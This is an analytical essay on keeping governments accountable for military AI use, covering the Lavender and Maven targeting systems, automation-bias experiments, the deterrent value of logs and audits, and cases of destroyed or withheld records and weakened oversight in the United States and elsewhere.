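A notorious example of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The check often consisted of confirming that the target was male, although officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

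The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot check either version without the army's records.

If the officers were right, one person would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. At an error rate of one in ten, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and a quick check of each target's sex would catch few of them.

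Approving the software beforehand would not necessarily have helped. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender could have passed the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, because the problem was how soldiers used it. Someone who approved the first version of Maven, the American system, would not have considered its use for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey point out that it began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting system after operators experimented with it.

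American officials tend to answer such worries by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026. The law makes commanders responsible for their strikes but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Hegseth's statement would be true whether an officer spent two hours or 20 seconds on a target.

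Experiments suggest that people defer to machines, sometimes for no good reason. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), volunteers briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians, then had to identify one image from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The volunteers were not soldiers and the task was simulated, but they had been asked to take it as seriously as if lives were at stake.

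Familiarity with AI changes how people rely on it, but doesn't necessarily stop them from relying on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, some of them with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make people overconfident in AI.

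A person can also make a good system's results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was better at the task and to worsen them when the AI was. That supports Santoro's doubts about an operator who overrides a system more accurate than she is. It also gives a reason to use people where they have the advantage, for example in judging whether a minister's explanation makes sense, and to leave counting ships to software.

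One remedy is to make the approver give her own answer before she sees the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that measures like this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although users liked the most effective designs least. The remedy is only partial, because Holbrook's volunteers also answered first and still changed their minds. An approver probably also needs a separate source of evidence, so that she has some reason to keep her answer when the recommendation differs.

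The reviewer also needs time, which depends partly on staffing. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war with Iran, and that it remained unclear whether a human had verified the school in Minab as a target. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. With 150 reviewers in three shifts of 50, each target could get 72 minutes. Adding reviewers helps when there are many targets, but not when a missile is four minutes away. Reviewers can also start work on fixed targets, such as buildings, weeks before a war.

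A government could test whether its approvers are careful. Airport security software sometimes inserts a fake image of a gun into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. An inspector could likewise mix 20 invented requests, each with a serious flaw such as a school on the site of an old barracks, into 1,000 real ones, and withdraw any that were approved before a weapon moved. An approver who caught 18 of the 20 would be doing useful work even if she approved nearly every real request, but if she caught only two, her review would be of little use whether it took 20 seconds or a week.

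## Whether being recorded deters

After-the-fact review can prevent a strike only if the prospect of it changes the minister's mind. In economists' models, he holds back if the expected penalty for breaking the law is greater than what he hopes to gain. The expected penalty is the chance that the act will be recorded, times the chance that somebody will review the record, times the chance that the review will lead to a sanction, times the severity of that sanction.

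The expected penalty is the sentence multiplied by the chance of each step needed to impose it, so one very small chance keeps it small. A tamper-evident log mainly raises the chance that a record will exist. In an invented example, a minister would accept two years in prison to provoke a neighbouring country, and the penalty is 20 years. Usable evidence has a one in ten chance of surviving without a log and is certain to survive with a perfect one. The table compares two countries that differ only in what happens after that.

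| All figures invented | Country with weak review | Country with strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of review, if a record exists | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a sanction, if there is a review | 5% | 50% |
| Weight of the sanction | 20 years | 20 years |
| Expected cost without the log | 0.04 years (two weeks) | 0.8 years (ten months) |
| Expected cost with the log | 0.4 years (five months) | 8 years |
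| What the log changes | Nothing: he gives the order either way | He gives the order without the log and drops it with the log |

The log makes his expected punishment ten times larger in both countries, but in the first country that is still only five months, which is too little to deter him. The chance of a sanction after review would have to rise from 5 per cent to more than 25 per cent to deter him there. Lengthening the sentence would be a poor substitute, since it would have to exceed 100 years.

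Whether a log deters a minister depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught and punished. It cannot deter him if he doesn't know it exists, but it might if he wrongly believes a judge reads it every day. A good log could also raise the actual chance of prosecution a little, because prosecutors are more willing to bring a case when they have the evidence.

Some people behave better simply because somebody is watching, whatever the penalty. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) summarises a large body of research on this, but the camera studies it cites suggest that the likelihood of being caught matters a good deal. Speed cameras cut the proportion of vehicles speeding by up to 65 per cent across 35 studies, while surveillance cameras in public places cut crime by only 16 per cent across 44 studies, mostly in car parks. A speed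 camera records the number plate and a fine follows, but footage of a street fight is useful only if somebody can identify the people in it.

### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Governments face a similar choice with factories and medicines. They can set safety rules in advance, or let companies act and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations that decide which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the person who causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue that person, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents, not deliberate provocations, but his list is still useful for judging which approach would work better on a head of government.

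Liability has the advantage over regulation when the person taking a risk understands it better than a regulator would, because he can choose the best way to avoid the harm. A head of government usually knows more than an outside approver about the enemy and his own forces. That is a good reason to let him act first in an emergency, but only if he will use what he knows to avoid unlawful harm. In the Pyongyang case, the purpose of the flights was the most important thing that the president and his minister knew and others did not.

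Being recorded deters less when the possible harm far exceeds what the person responsible can lose. A company with $1 million that risks causing $100 million of damage can lose only what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A head of government is an extreme case. No individual could pay for the damage of a war, and a court can imprison him for only one lifetime whether his order kills five people or 50,000.

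A lawsuit or prosecution is also unlikely. The victims of a secret operation may not know who attacked them, and courts are often unwilling to judge military decisions. In Trump v. United States (2024), the US Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Prosecuting a former president over a military order would be very hard, even with a good record of it.

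Liability is cheaper to run than prior approval, because a court sits only when something has gone wrong, while an approver has to review every request. The difference matters for a force like US Cyber Command, which reports about 22 missions a day. It hardly matters for bombing campaigns, because governments start few of them and spend a great deal on each.

The case for requiring approval is strong for anything that could start a war, because the leader couldn't pay for the harm and is unlikely to be tried. For quick, frequent and minor operations, the leader's better knowledge than an approver's and the work of approving each one favour later review. Shavell drew a similar line for private activities and thought those that seriously endanger health or the environment needed direct constraints.

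In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using only one. He showed that each falls short by itself, because the regulator lacks perfect information and the threat of liability is too weak if some people who cause harm escape a lawsuit or cannot pay.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives uncertainty as a different reason for combining liability with rules set beforehand. Under negligence law, people pay for harm only if they took too little care, and they may not know in advance how much care a court will demand. They may take too little if they expect a lenient court, or too much if they fear a strict one. A rule set beforehand can correct this by requiring a minimum level of care from everyone.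 That minimum can be lower than it would be if the rule were the only safeguard, because people who meet it can still be held liable.

The law of self-defence is uncertain in the same way. Suppose a minister may strike first only if an attack is imminent, but does not know whether reviewers will require a 20 per cent chance of attack or a 60 per cent chance. A legislature that relied on approval alone might require him to get outside consent whenever the chance was below 60 per cent. If it also had effective review, it could require consent only below 20 per cent and let the reviewers judge the cases in between, so fewer urgent decisions would have to wait. These figures are also invented, but the minister in the radar example would have needed consent under either rule, because his system put the chance at 3 per cent.

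Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument of Kolstad and colleagues needed an additional, mild premise to work. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* argues for combining the two where money cannot fully compensate the victims because they are dead or badly injured. War has such victims, but the model deals with victims who can affect how much danger they are in, and the crew of a radar station usually cannot. All this work also assumes that penalties change behaviour, which researchers have since tested on people who use force or spend money for the state.

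### Police officers with cameras

The first randomised trial of police body cameras took place in 2012 and 2013 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Each week, researchers randomly chose the shifts on which the 54 front-line officers would wear cameras, for a total of 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without. On camera shifts, officers had to film almost every encounter and tell people they were being filmed.

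The department recorded 8 uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without them. Force was about twice as common without cameras, but the numbers are so small that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just under one to almost five. Complaints from the public fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it.

The same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, and force fell on both, from 60–70 incidents a year to 25. Ariel and two colleagues, one of whom worked in the department, think officers learned restraint on camera and kept it up off camera. They may be right, in which case comparing the shifts understates the cameras' effect. But officers reported their own use of force, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting, and something else may have changed in the department that year.

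A much larger trial in Washington, DC, assigned cameras to officers instead of shifts, so no officer switched between the two groups. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock compared 1,189 officers who received cameras with 1,035 who did not, for at least seven months. They found no detectable effect. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the standard error was 87, so the result is consistent with a moderate fall or a larger rise. Officers with cameras received slightly more complaints, which chance could also explain.

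Yokum and colleagues checked whether two things could be hiding an effect of the cameras. Officers with and without cameras often worked together, and about a third of calls drew both, so the cameras might have restrained everyone. But use of force and complaints did not change in either group when the cameras arrived. Bystanders with phones might also have been filming the police already, so the researchers checked incidents at night, when fewer people film, and still found no effect. Perhaps officers stop noticing a camera after a while.

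A trial of more than 400 officers in Las Vegas had the opposite result to the one in Washington, so the question remains unsettled. CNA (2017), an American research organisation, reported that officers with cameras drew significantly fewer complaints and filed significantly fewer reports of force.

One proposed explanation is that results depend on whether officers can choose when to record. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, analysed ten trials in which cameras had no effect on use of force on average. At three sites, officers had to record every encounter from the start, and force was 37 per cent lower on camera shifts. At three others, officers decided when to record, and force was 71 per cent higher on camera shifts. At the remaining four, officers ignored the experiment's rules on shifts with and without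 cameras, and force did not differ between the two.

The pattern is striking, but the groups are tiny and nobody assigned sites to them at random. Police departments that can make their officers follow a recording rule may also be better at controlling them in general. Washington doesn't fit the pattern. Its rules required officers to start recording as soon as a call came in, and they seem to have almost always done so, but their use of force did not fall.

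Discretion over recording also matters because a camera that is off records nothing. In the police force studied in *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, individual officers' average activation rates over six months ranged from zero to 72 per cent. An officer who never turns the camera on runs no risk of being punished for misconduct because of its footage. A minister who could choose which of his orders were logged could avoid that risk in the same way.

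Reviews that pool the studies have found only weak evidence that being recorded deters. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, combined 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras and the rest on measures such as training. Force was 11 per cent lower after a reform, with a plausible range from 25 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. The only statistically clear reduction, of 31 per cent in force and complaints together, came from two trials in which officers or departments had volunteered, which is discouraging for a log meant to restrain people who don't want one. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of an earlier review of 30 camera studies also reports little overall change in behaviour, though limiting officers' choice over when to record may reduce force.

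The camera trials changed whether officers were filmed, but not whether supervisors reviewed the footage or punished misconduct. If supervisors rarely did either, the calculation would predict a small effect. Experiments with audits come closer to testing these later steps.

### Officials who expect an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. After the villages had won their grants but before work began, Olken arranged for 283 of them, chosen at random, to be told that auditors would certainly come.

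He then measured how much money had gone missing. Engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about the wages they had received. They also built test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody is stealing. On average, the villages' accounts exceeded the engineers' estimates by about 24 per cent.

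Making an audit certain cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. This is much firmer evidence of deterrence than the camera trials, because the sample was large, the villages could not choose their group, and the engineers did not rely on what officials reported. But although the chance of an audit rose 25-fold, losses fell by less than a third, and almost 20 per cent of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming.

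The low chance of punishment probably explains much of that. The auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, which would not prove theft in court, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Shame may have mattered more, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. A ministry with a secret log would not face such a meeting, but a parliamentary committee that could publish a short finding would expose it to something similar.

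Some officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives when they expected an audit. Olken reads this as a hint that one kind of corruption can replace another. If ministers' orders to an AI system went into a permanent log, more of the real discussion would presumably move to private phones and safe houses.

The same experiment also tested review by villagers as an alternative to audits. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explain their spending, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the average loss barely changed. The comment forms reduced losses only where schools handed them out without the village government's involvement, so the officials under review could not control who complained.

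Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, which let researchers compare places with and without an earlier audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. The study covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 of the audits were repeat visits, according to figures in Varella (2020), *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*

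The published article, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2018), estimates that most of the reduction came from politicians' belief that corruption would have consequences for them other than losing votes. That estimate depends on a model of how politicians behave, so it is less certain than the 8 per cent, but it fits the calculation well. A Brazilian mayor cannot dismiss the federal police or the federal prosecutors, whereas the head of a national government may have appointed both.

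### The FBI's searches of foreign intelligence

The FBI's searches of surveillance data are closer to a state's secret use of AI, but the evidence on them is weaker. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The data also includes messages Americans send to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for an American's name. The FBI's systems log these searches. Justice Department lawyers audit samples of them and report violations to the FISA court.

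The audits exposed improper searches about protesters, donors to a congressional campaign and people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The agents made these searches even though the system logged what they typed. Many seem to have misunderstood the rules, and logging would not deter an agent who thought a search was allowed.

In 2021 the FBI began tightening its procedures for searching Section 702 data. Agents had to choose to include that data in a search, whereas some systems had previously included it automatically. They had to write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American in advance. The reported number of searches for Americans has fallen steeply since the changes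 began, and the FISA court has noted that agents follow the rules better.

The audits may not explain the fall in searches, because several other things changed at the same time. Changing the default setting would have cut the number of searches even if no agent feared an auditor. The government also changed how it counted searches, and a large batch in one hacking investigation had inflated an earlier total. No comparable group of agents kept working under the old rules. The published totals also mix proper searches with improper ones, so a fall might mean that agents have stopped making improper searches or that they are missing leads.

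The abuses continued after the log and the audits were in place, and the improvement came after the FBI added approval, written reasons and better training. The audits helped by showing the court and Congress what needed fixing, a benefit that does not depend on deterrence.

### Why a leader is harder to deter

Police officers, village officials, mayors and FBI agents all answer to somebody who can discipline or prosecute them. A head of government is in charge of most of the people who would discipline or prosecute him, and he may be able to remove the inspectors who would read the log.

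Whether a leader faces punishment also depends on whether his plan succeeds. A leader who provokes a war and wins it may be too popular to prosecute, and one who uses the war to claim emergency powers may end up controlling the courts, whereas a village official who steals gravel gains no control over the auditors. If a leader thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of success, and that success would protect him completely, then even a certain 20-year sentence for failure gives him an expected sentence of only six years. He may also overrate his chances, as leaders often do before wars.

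A leader who already expects to lose office or go to prison has even less to fear from another charge, and a war might save him. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. A much-cited example is the Argentine military government's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, at a time of economic crisis and protests at home. Argentina lost, and a military court later convicted its ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, of mishandling the war, a charge closer to losing it than to starting it. President Carlos Menem pardoned him in 1989.

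Pardons weaken the threat of punishment even in countries that convict their leaders. South Korea convicted Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power in a coup, and then pardoned him in 1997, about two years after his arrest. Yoon's 23-year sentence may deter his successors somewhat, but the effect will depend partly on whether he serves it.

The field evidence applies better to the people a leader needs. A minister, a general or an engineer has superiors, a career and perhaps decades to live under later governments, and may also doubt that the president will grant a pardon. A log that names everyone who passed on an order gives each of them a reason to ask for it in writing or to stall, for example by claiming that the drones need maintenance. The Seoul courts thought that roughly this kind of stalling had limited the Pyongyang flights.

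A state's use of AI also weakens this indirect deterrent, because it leaves fewer people to deter. But if the system will not launch without an outside signature, the log can still deter the engineers who would have to remove that rule.

### What approval adds to a record

Officials have much more to fear from review when the law requires prior approval, because a missing approval is easy to prove. To show that a strike on a neighbouring state was not self-defence, a prosecutor has to establish what that state's fleet was about to do and what the minister who ordered the strike believed. If the law required outside consent, the prosecutor needs only the launch time and the approver's register to show that the strike went ahead without it.

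The effect can be large in the invented country with weak review. Suppose the simpler case raises the chance of a sanction there from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. The table shows the expected penalty for a minister who strikes without consent, with the other figures unchanged.

| All figures invented | No log | Perfect log |
|---|---|---|
| No approval rule | Two weeks | Five months |
| Approval required by law | Three months | 2.4 years |

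He was willing to risk two years, so only the combination stops him, and only if the courts take the missing approval seriously. If they treated it as a paperwork lapse, with a penalty of two years instead of 20, the expected penalty would drop back to three months.

The record in turn helps enforce the approval rule, because governments evade approval through how they describe their actions. A minister might use a standing approval for missile defence to hit a radar station, or split one campaign into a dozen small operations that each stay below the threshold for approval. A reviewer can use the record to check what each weapon hit and add up the operations.

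Asking for approval also leaves a record of the minister's stated reasons outside the ministry. If he tells the judge that a fleet is about to attack, and the log shows that his own system had just reported to him that it was on exercise, the two documents together are good evidence that he lied. The judge's consent might protect him if there were no log, and he could still claim that he had acted on some other ground if he had made no request.

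One check can also weaken another. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data and found that the invitations and comment forms had a large effect on missing spending in villages that expected no audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages that expected one. They argue that a credible official check can make villagers less inclined to do their own checking.

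A judge who approves strikes and a committee that reviews them might each leave the work to the other, which is the risk Vermeule describes. A legislature could reduce that risk by having the judge decide whether the minister's stated grounds justified the strike and having the committee find out whether those grounds were true.

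## Whether reviewers get the record and act on it

A minister who gives an unlawful order may not need to forge a log entry to escape punishment, because he often has some influence over whether reviewers see the record, keep their jobs and can punish him. His government may appoint the inspectors, and its lawyers may tell other officials what the law requires.

### Destroyed records

In 2002 CIA officers filmed the interrogation of two al-Qaeda suspects, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, at a secret prison in Thailand. The interrogators waterboarded both men. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, ordered the destruction of all 92 tapes without first telling the CIA's general counsel.

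The CIA admitted in December 2007 that it had destroyed the tapes, when The New York Times was about to report it. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, said the tapes no longer had intelligence value and that a leak could have exposed the interrogators to revenge by al-Qaeda. That danger was real, but it was not the only motive. In an internal email that became public in 2010, a colleague wrote that Rodriguez thought the tapes would be "devastating" to the agency if people saw them out of context. A federal prosecutor investigated for almost three years, and in November 2010 the Justice Department announced that nobody would face charges for destroying the tapes.

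In February 2003, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA, had written to the agency urging it not to destroy the tapes. The agency had told her about them, but she had no copy.

The tapes were incomplete even before Rodriguez gave his order. In 2003 the CIA inspector general's staff compared them with the written logs and cables, and found 11 blank tapes and a 21-hour gap that included two waterboarding sessions. The cables survived, so reviewers still had a record of the same events after the tapes were destroyed. When news of the destruction broke in 2007, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee began reading the cables to find out what the tapes had shown. That work grew into a study that drew on more than six million pages of documents.

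In 2016, the Royal Military Police were investigating claims that British special forces soldiers had killed unarmed Afghans on night raids, and they wanted to copy a server at special forces headquarters. Before they could, contractors permanently deleted an unknown amount of data, although the police had told headquarters to preserve it. Officials said the deletion was technical work connected with a move to a new system. The police closed their investigation in 2019 without any prosecutions.

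A public inquiry led by a senior judge, Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, is now examining the killings and the deletion, including whether anyone can recover the data. In evidence that the inquiry published in December 2025, a former senior officer claimed that the director of special forces had learned of the suspicions in 2011 and deliberately kept them from the military police. If he is right, the investigators, who were short of data, also started late because the people who first saw the warning signs worked for the organisation under suspicion.

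### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that Donald Trump's administration said was carrying drugs. They killed 11 people, including two who survived the first strike and died in a later one on the wreckage. The government published a short video of the first strike that day, but not of the later one.

Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon for the orders behind the campaign in September and for its legal justification in October. On 31 October they published their letters and said they had received neither.

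Congress then held back a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees the orders and the unedited videos. This condition was in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Admiral Frank Bradley, who had commanded the operation on 2 September, had already shown the full video to a few senior lawmakers, and on 17 December he showed it to members of both committees. Hegseth refused to release it to the public, saying it was top secret.

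The pressure therefore had some effect, although a smaller travel budget does not stop strikes. Public accounts leave it unclear whether the committees also received every order and the videos of the later attacks. Watching a video at a briefing is much less useful than having a copy, which staff can compare with the orders and radio traffic.

The video did not settle the argument either. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the strikes were lawful and said the survivors had been trying to right a boat loaded with drugs. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, indicated he was ready to end his committee's inquiry. They had all seen the same evidence, so a better log would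 probably not have changed many minds.

### The school in Minab

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March 2026 of its strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials who knew of the plans said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). No report seems to have appeared by early December.

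The official explanation is that the investigation is not over, but officials involved in it say it has been nearly complete for months. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of the investigation's completion, so the Pentagon could delay the deadline indefinitely by not declaring the investigation complete.

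Most of what is known about AI's part comes from those officials, who spoke anonymously. They blamed a series of smaller errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The site entered Maven, the military's targeting software, with an old label describing it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and later appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven helped staff do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some staff expected the software to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

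Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added features that look for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This partly supports Kevin Baker's view that old information led the system to the school, but it does not show how Maven ranked the site, what it displayed to the officers or who checked the result.

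People had also missed chances to catch the mistake. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hegseth had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90 per cent, leaving one person in the command that carried out the strike, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Even a perfect log of Maven would not have contained the analyst's note, so reviewers would also have needed the other system's records.

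Outside investigators have publicly drawn stronger conclusions about the Minab school strike than the Pentagon has. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The mission also cannot make the Pentagon hand over its logs. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

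### Dismissed inspectors

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon, whose office would be an obvious reviewer of a military AI log. Cornett (2025) reports in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* that the White House also sent a dismissal email to the Treasury, where the inspector general post was already vacant.

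A president may dismiss an inspector general, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal. Trump gave no notice, and the dismissal emails cited only "changing priorities". Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. Judge Ana Reyes concluded that he had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. According to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit, she put off deciding whether they were entitled to anything else until the Supreme Court ruled in another case about the president's power to dismiss officials.

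So the notice rule, which Congress had strengthened in 2022, did not keep any inspector in office. The dismissals also frightened the remaining staff. In February 2025, Trump dismissed another inspector at the aid agency USAID, a day after that inspector warned that staff cuts had put $489 million of food at risk. One employee told Senate investigators that even the most junior auditors had noticed the timing, and another said people were "terrified to do their work".

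Some critical work continued despite the fear. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office, under an acting head, reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by using Signal, a private messaging app, to share details of coming strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview, and his phone no longer held many of the messages. The investigators relied largely on the copy in The Atlantic, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. That copy outside the government made the review possible, but it existed by luck and is hardly a model for how to keep records.

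### The dispute over presidential records

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers White House papers, including those of the National Security Council. Congress passed it after Watergate. In July 1974 the Supreme Court had ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he resigned 16 days later. The act makes a president's official records public property and requires him to preserve them.

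On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* that the act was unconstitutional because Congress had exceeded its powers and intruded on the president's independence. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. One office could therefore release the whole White House from a duty that every president since 1978 had accepted.

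The administration's lawyers also argue that keeping all these records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The concern about frankness has some merit, and it also applies to a log of objections, because a lawyer who expects her doubts to become public may keep them to herself.

Days after the opinion, the White House counsel issued new guidance to replace the act. Polantz and Sneed (2026) report in *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* that the guidance covered only emails and text messages, did not mention the president's or vice president's own records, and appeared to leave out disappearing messages. A government lawyer said the "lion's share" of records was safe because the White House kept the work staff did on its phones.

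Historians and transparency groups sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates ruled that the act was probably constitutional. He ordered most White House staff, including the National Security Council, to comply with it. They may not send official messages from private or disappearing accounts unless they copy an official account, according to DRG News (2026).

But the order does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance. Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that Bates had found three kinds of record at risk: those on personal devices, those the president or vice president personally creates, and those the president discards. The order deals well with staff who use personal phones, but a president who threw away his own notes would not be violating it.

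The government appealed. According to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026), judges on the appeal court in Washington pressed its lawyer hard at a hearing on 16 October. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. Congress has reacted less strongly than it did in 2002, when, according to Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026), members of both parties held hearings and introduced a bill over President George W. Bush's much smaller changes to how the act was applied.

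As these events show, a legal duty to keep a log can weaken suddenly, and the quickest remedy came from a judge whom the president could not dismiss. None of this proves that anyone has destroyed a record, and the White House says its aides may not delete electronic ones.

### Presidential immunity

A reviewer may obtain a complete record and still be unable to punish the person who gave the order. In Trump v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in July 2024 that former presidents have some immunity from criminal prosecution for official acts. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a president who feared prison might avoid the bold decisions the job requires. The immunity is absolute for a president's core powers and does not cover private acts. For other official acts, prosecutors may be able to overcome it by showing that the case would not intrude on the executive's work.

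The majority did not clearly settle which category a military order belongs to. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered navy commandos to assassinate a rival would be immune. Roberts accused the dissenters of fear-mongering with extreme examples, but he did not explain why Sotomayor's was wrong.

Two of the court's rules also make a log less useful. Judges may not examine the president's motive when deciding whether an act was official. Prosecutors generally may not use acts for which he is immune as evidence when trying him for something else. Suppose a president ordered the strike on the invented radar station to help himself win an election, and the log proved it. A court could not use that motive to treat the order as private, and a jury might never see the log entry. In South Korea, by contrast, the judges who convicted Yoon relied heavily on notes about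 the purpose of the drone flights.

Within weeks, the ruling led Jack Smith, the prosecutor who had charged Trump over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, to remove the allegations about Trump's dealings with Justice Department officials. Smith dropped the whole case after Trump won the November 2024 election, because the department does not prosecute a sitting president.

Presidential immunity does not cover the defence secretary, generals or engineers, though a president can pardon them for federal crimes. Congress can still impeach a president and use the log as evidence, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president.

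### Who should keep the copies

A legislature could address some of these failures by changing who holds the record and when they receive it. It could give another branch of government the checkpoints, which are short summaries used to detect later tampering. It could also require full copies to be kept outside the executive, set dates for automatic disclosure, or have the record sent to several independent recipients.

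| Failure | Checkpoint with another branch | Full copy outside the executive | Automatic disclosure date | Several independent recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys the record | Reveals the loss but restores nothing | Preserves the contents | Helps only if the record survives until then | All of them would have to lose their copies |
| The government withholds it | Shows later whether the version handed over is genuine | Reviewers can read it without asking | Works if nobody can postpone the date | One willing recipient may be enough |
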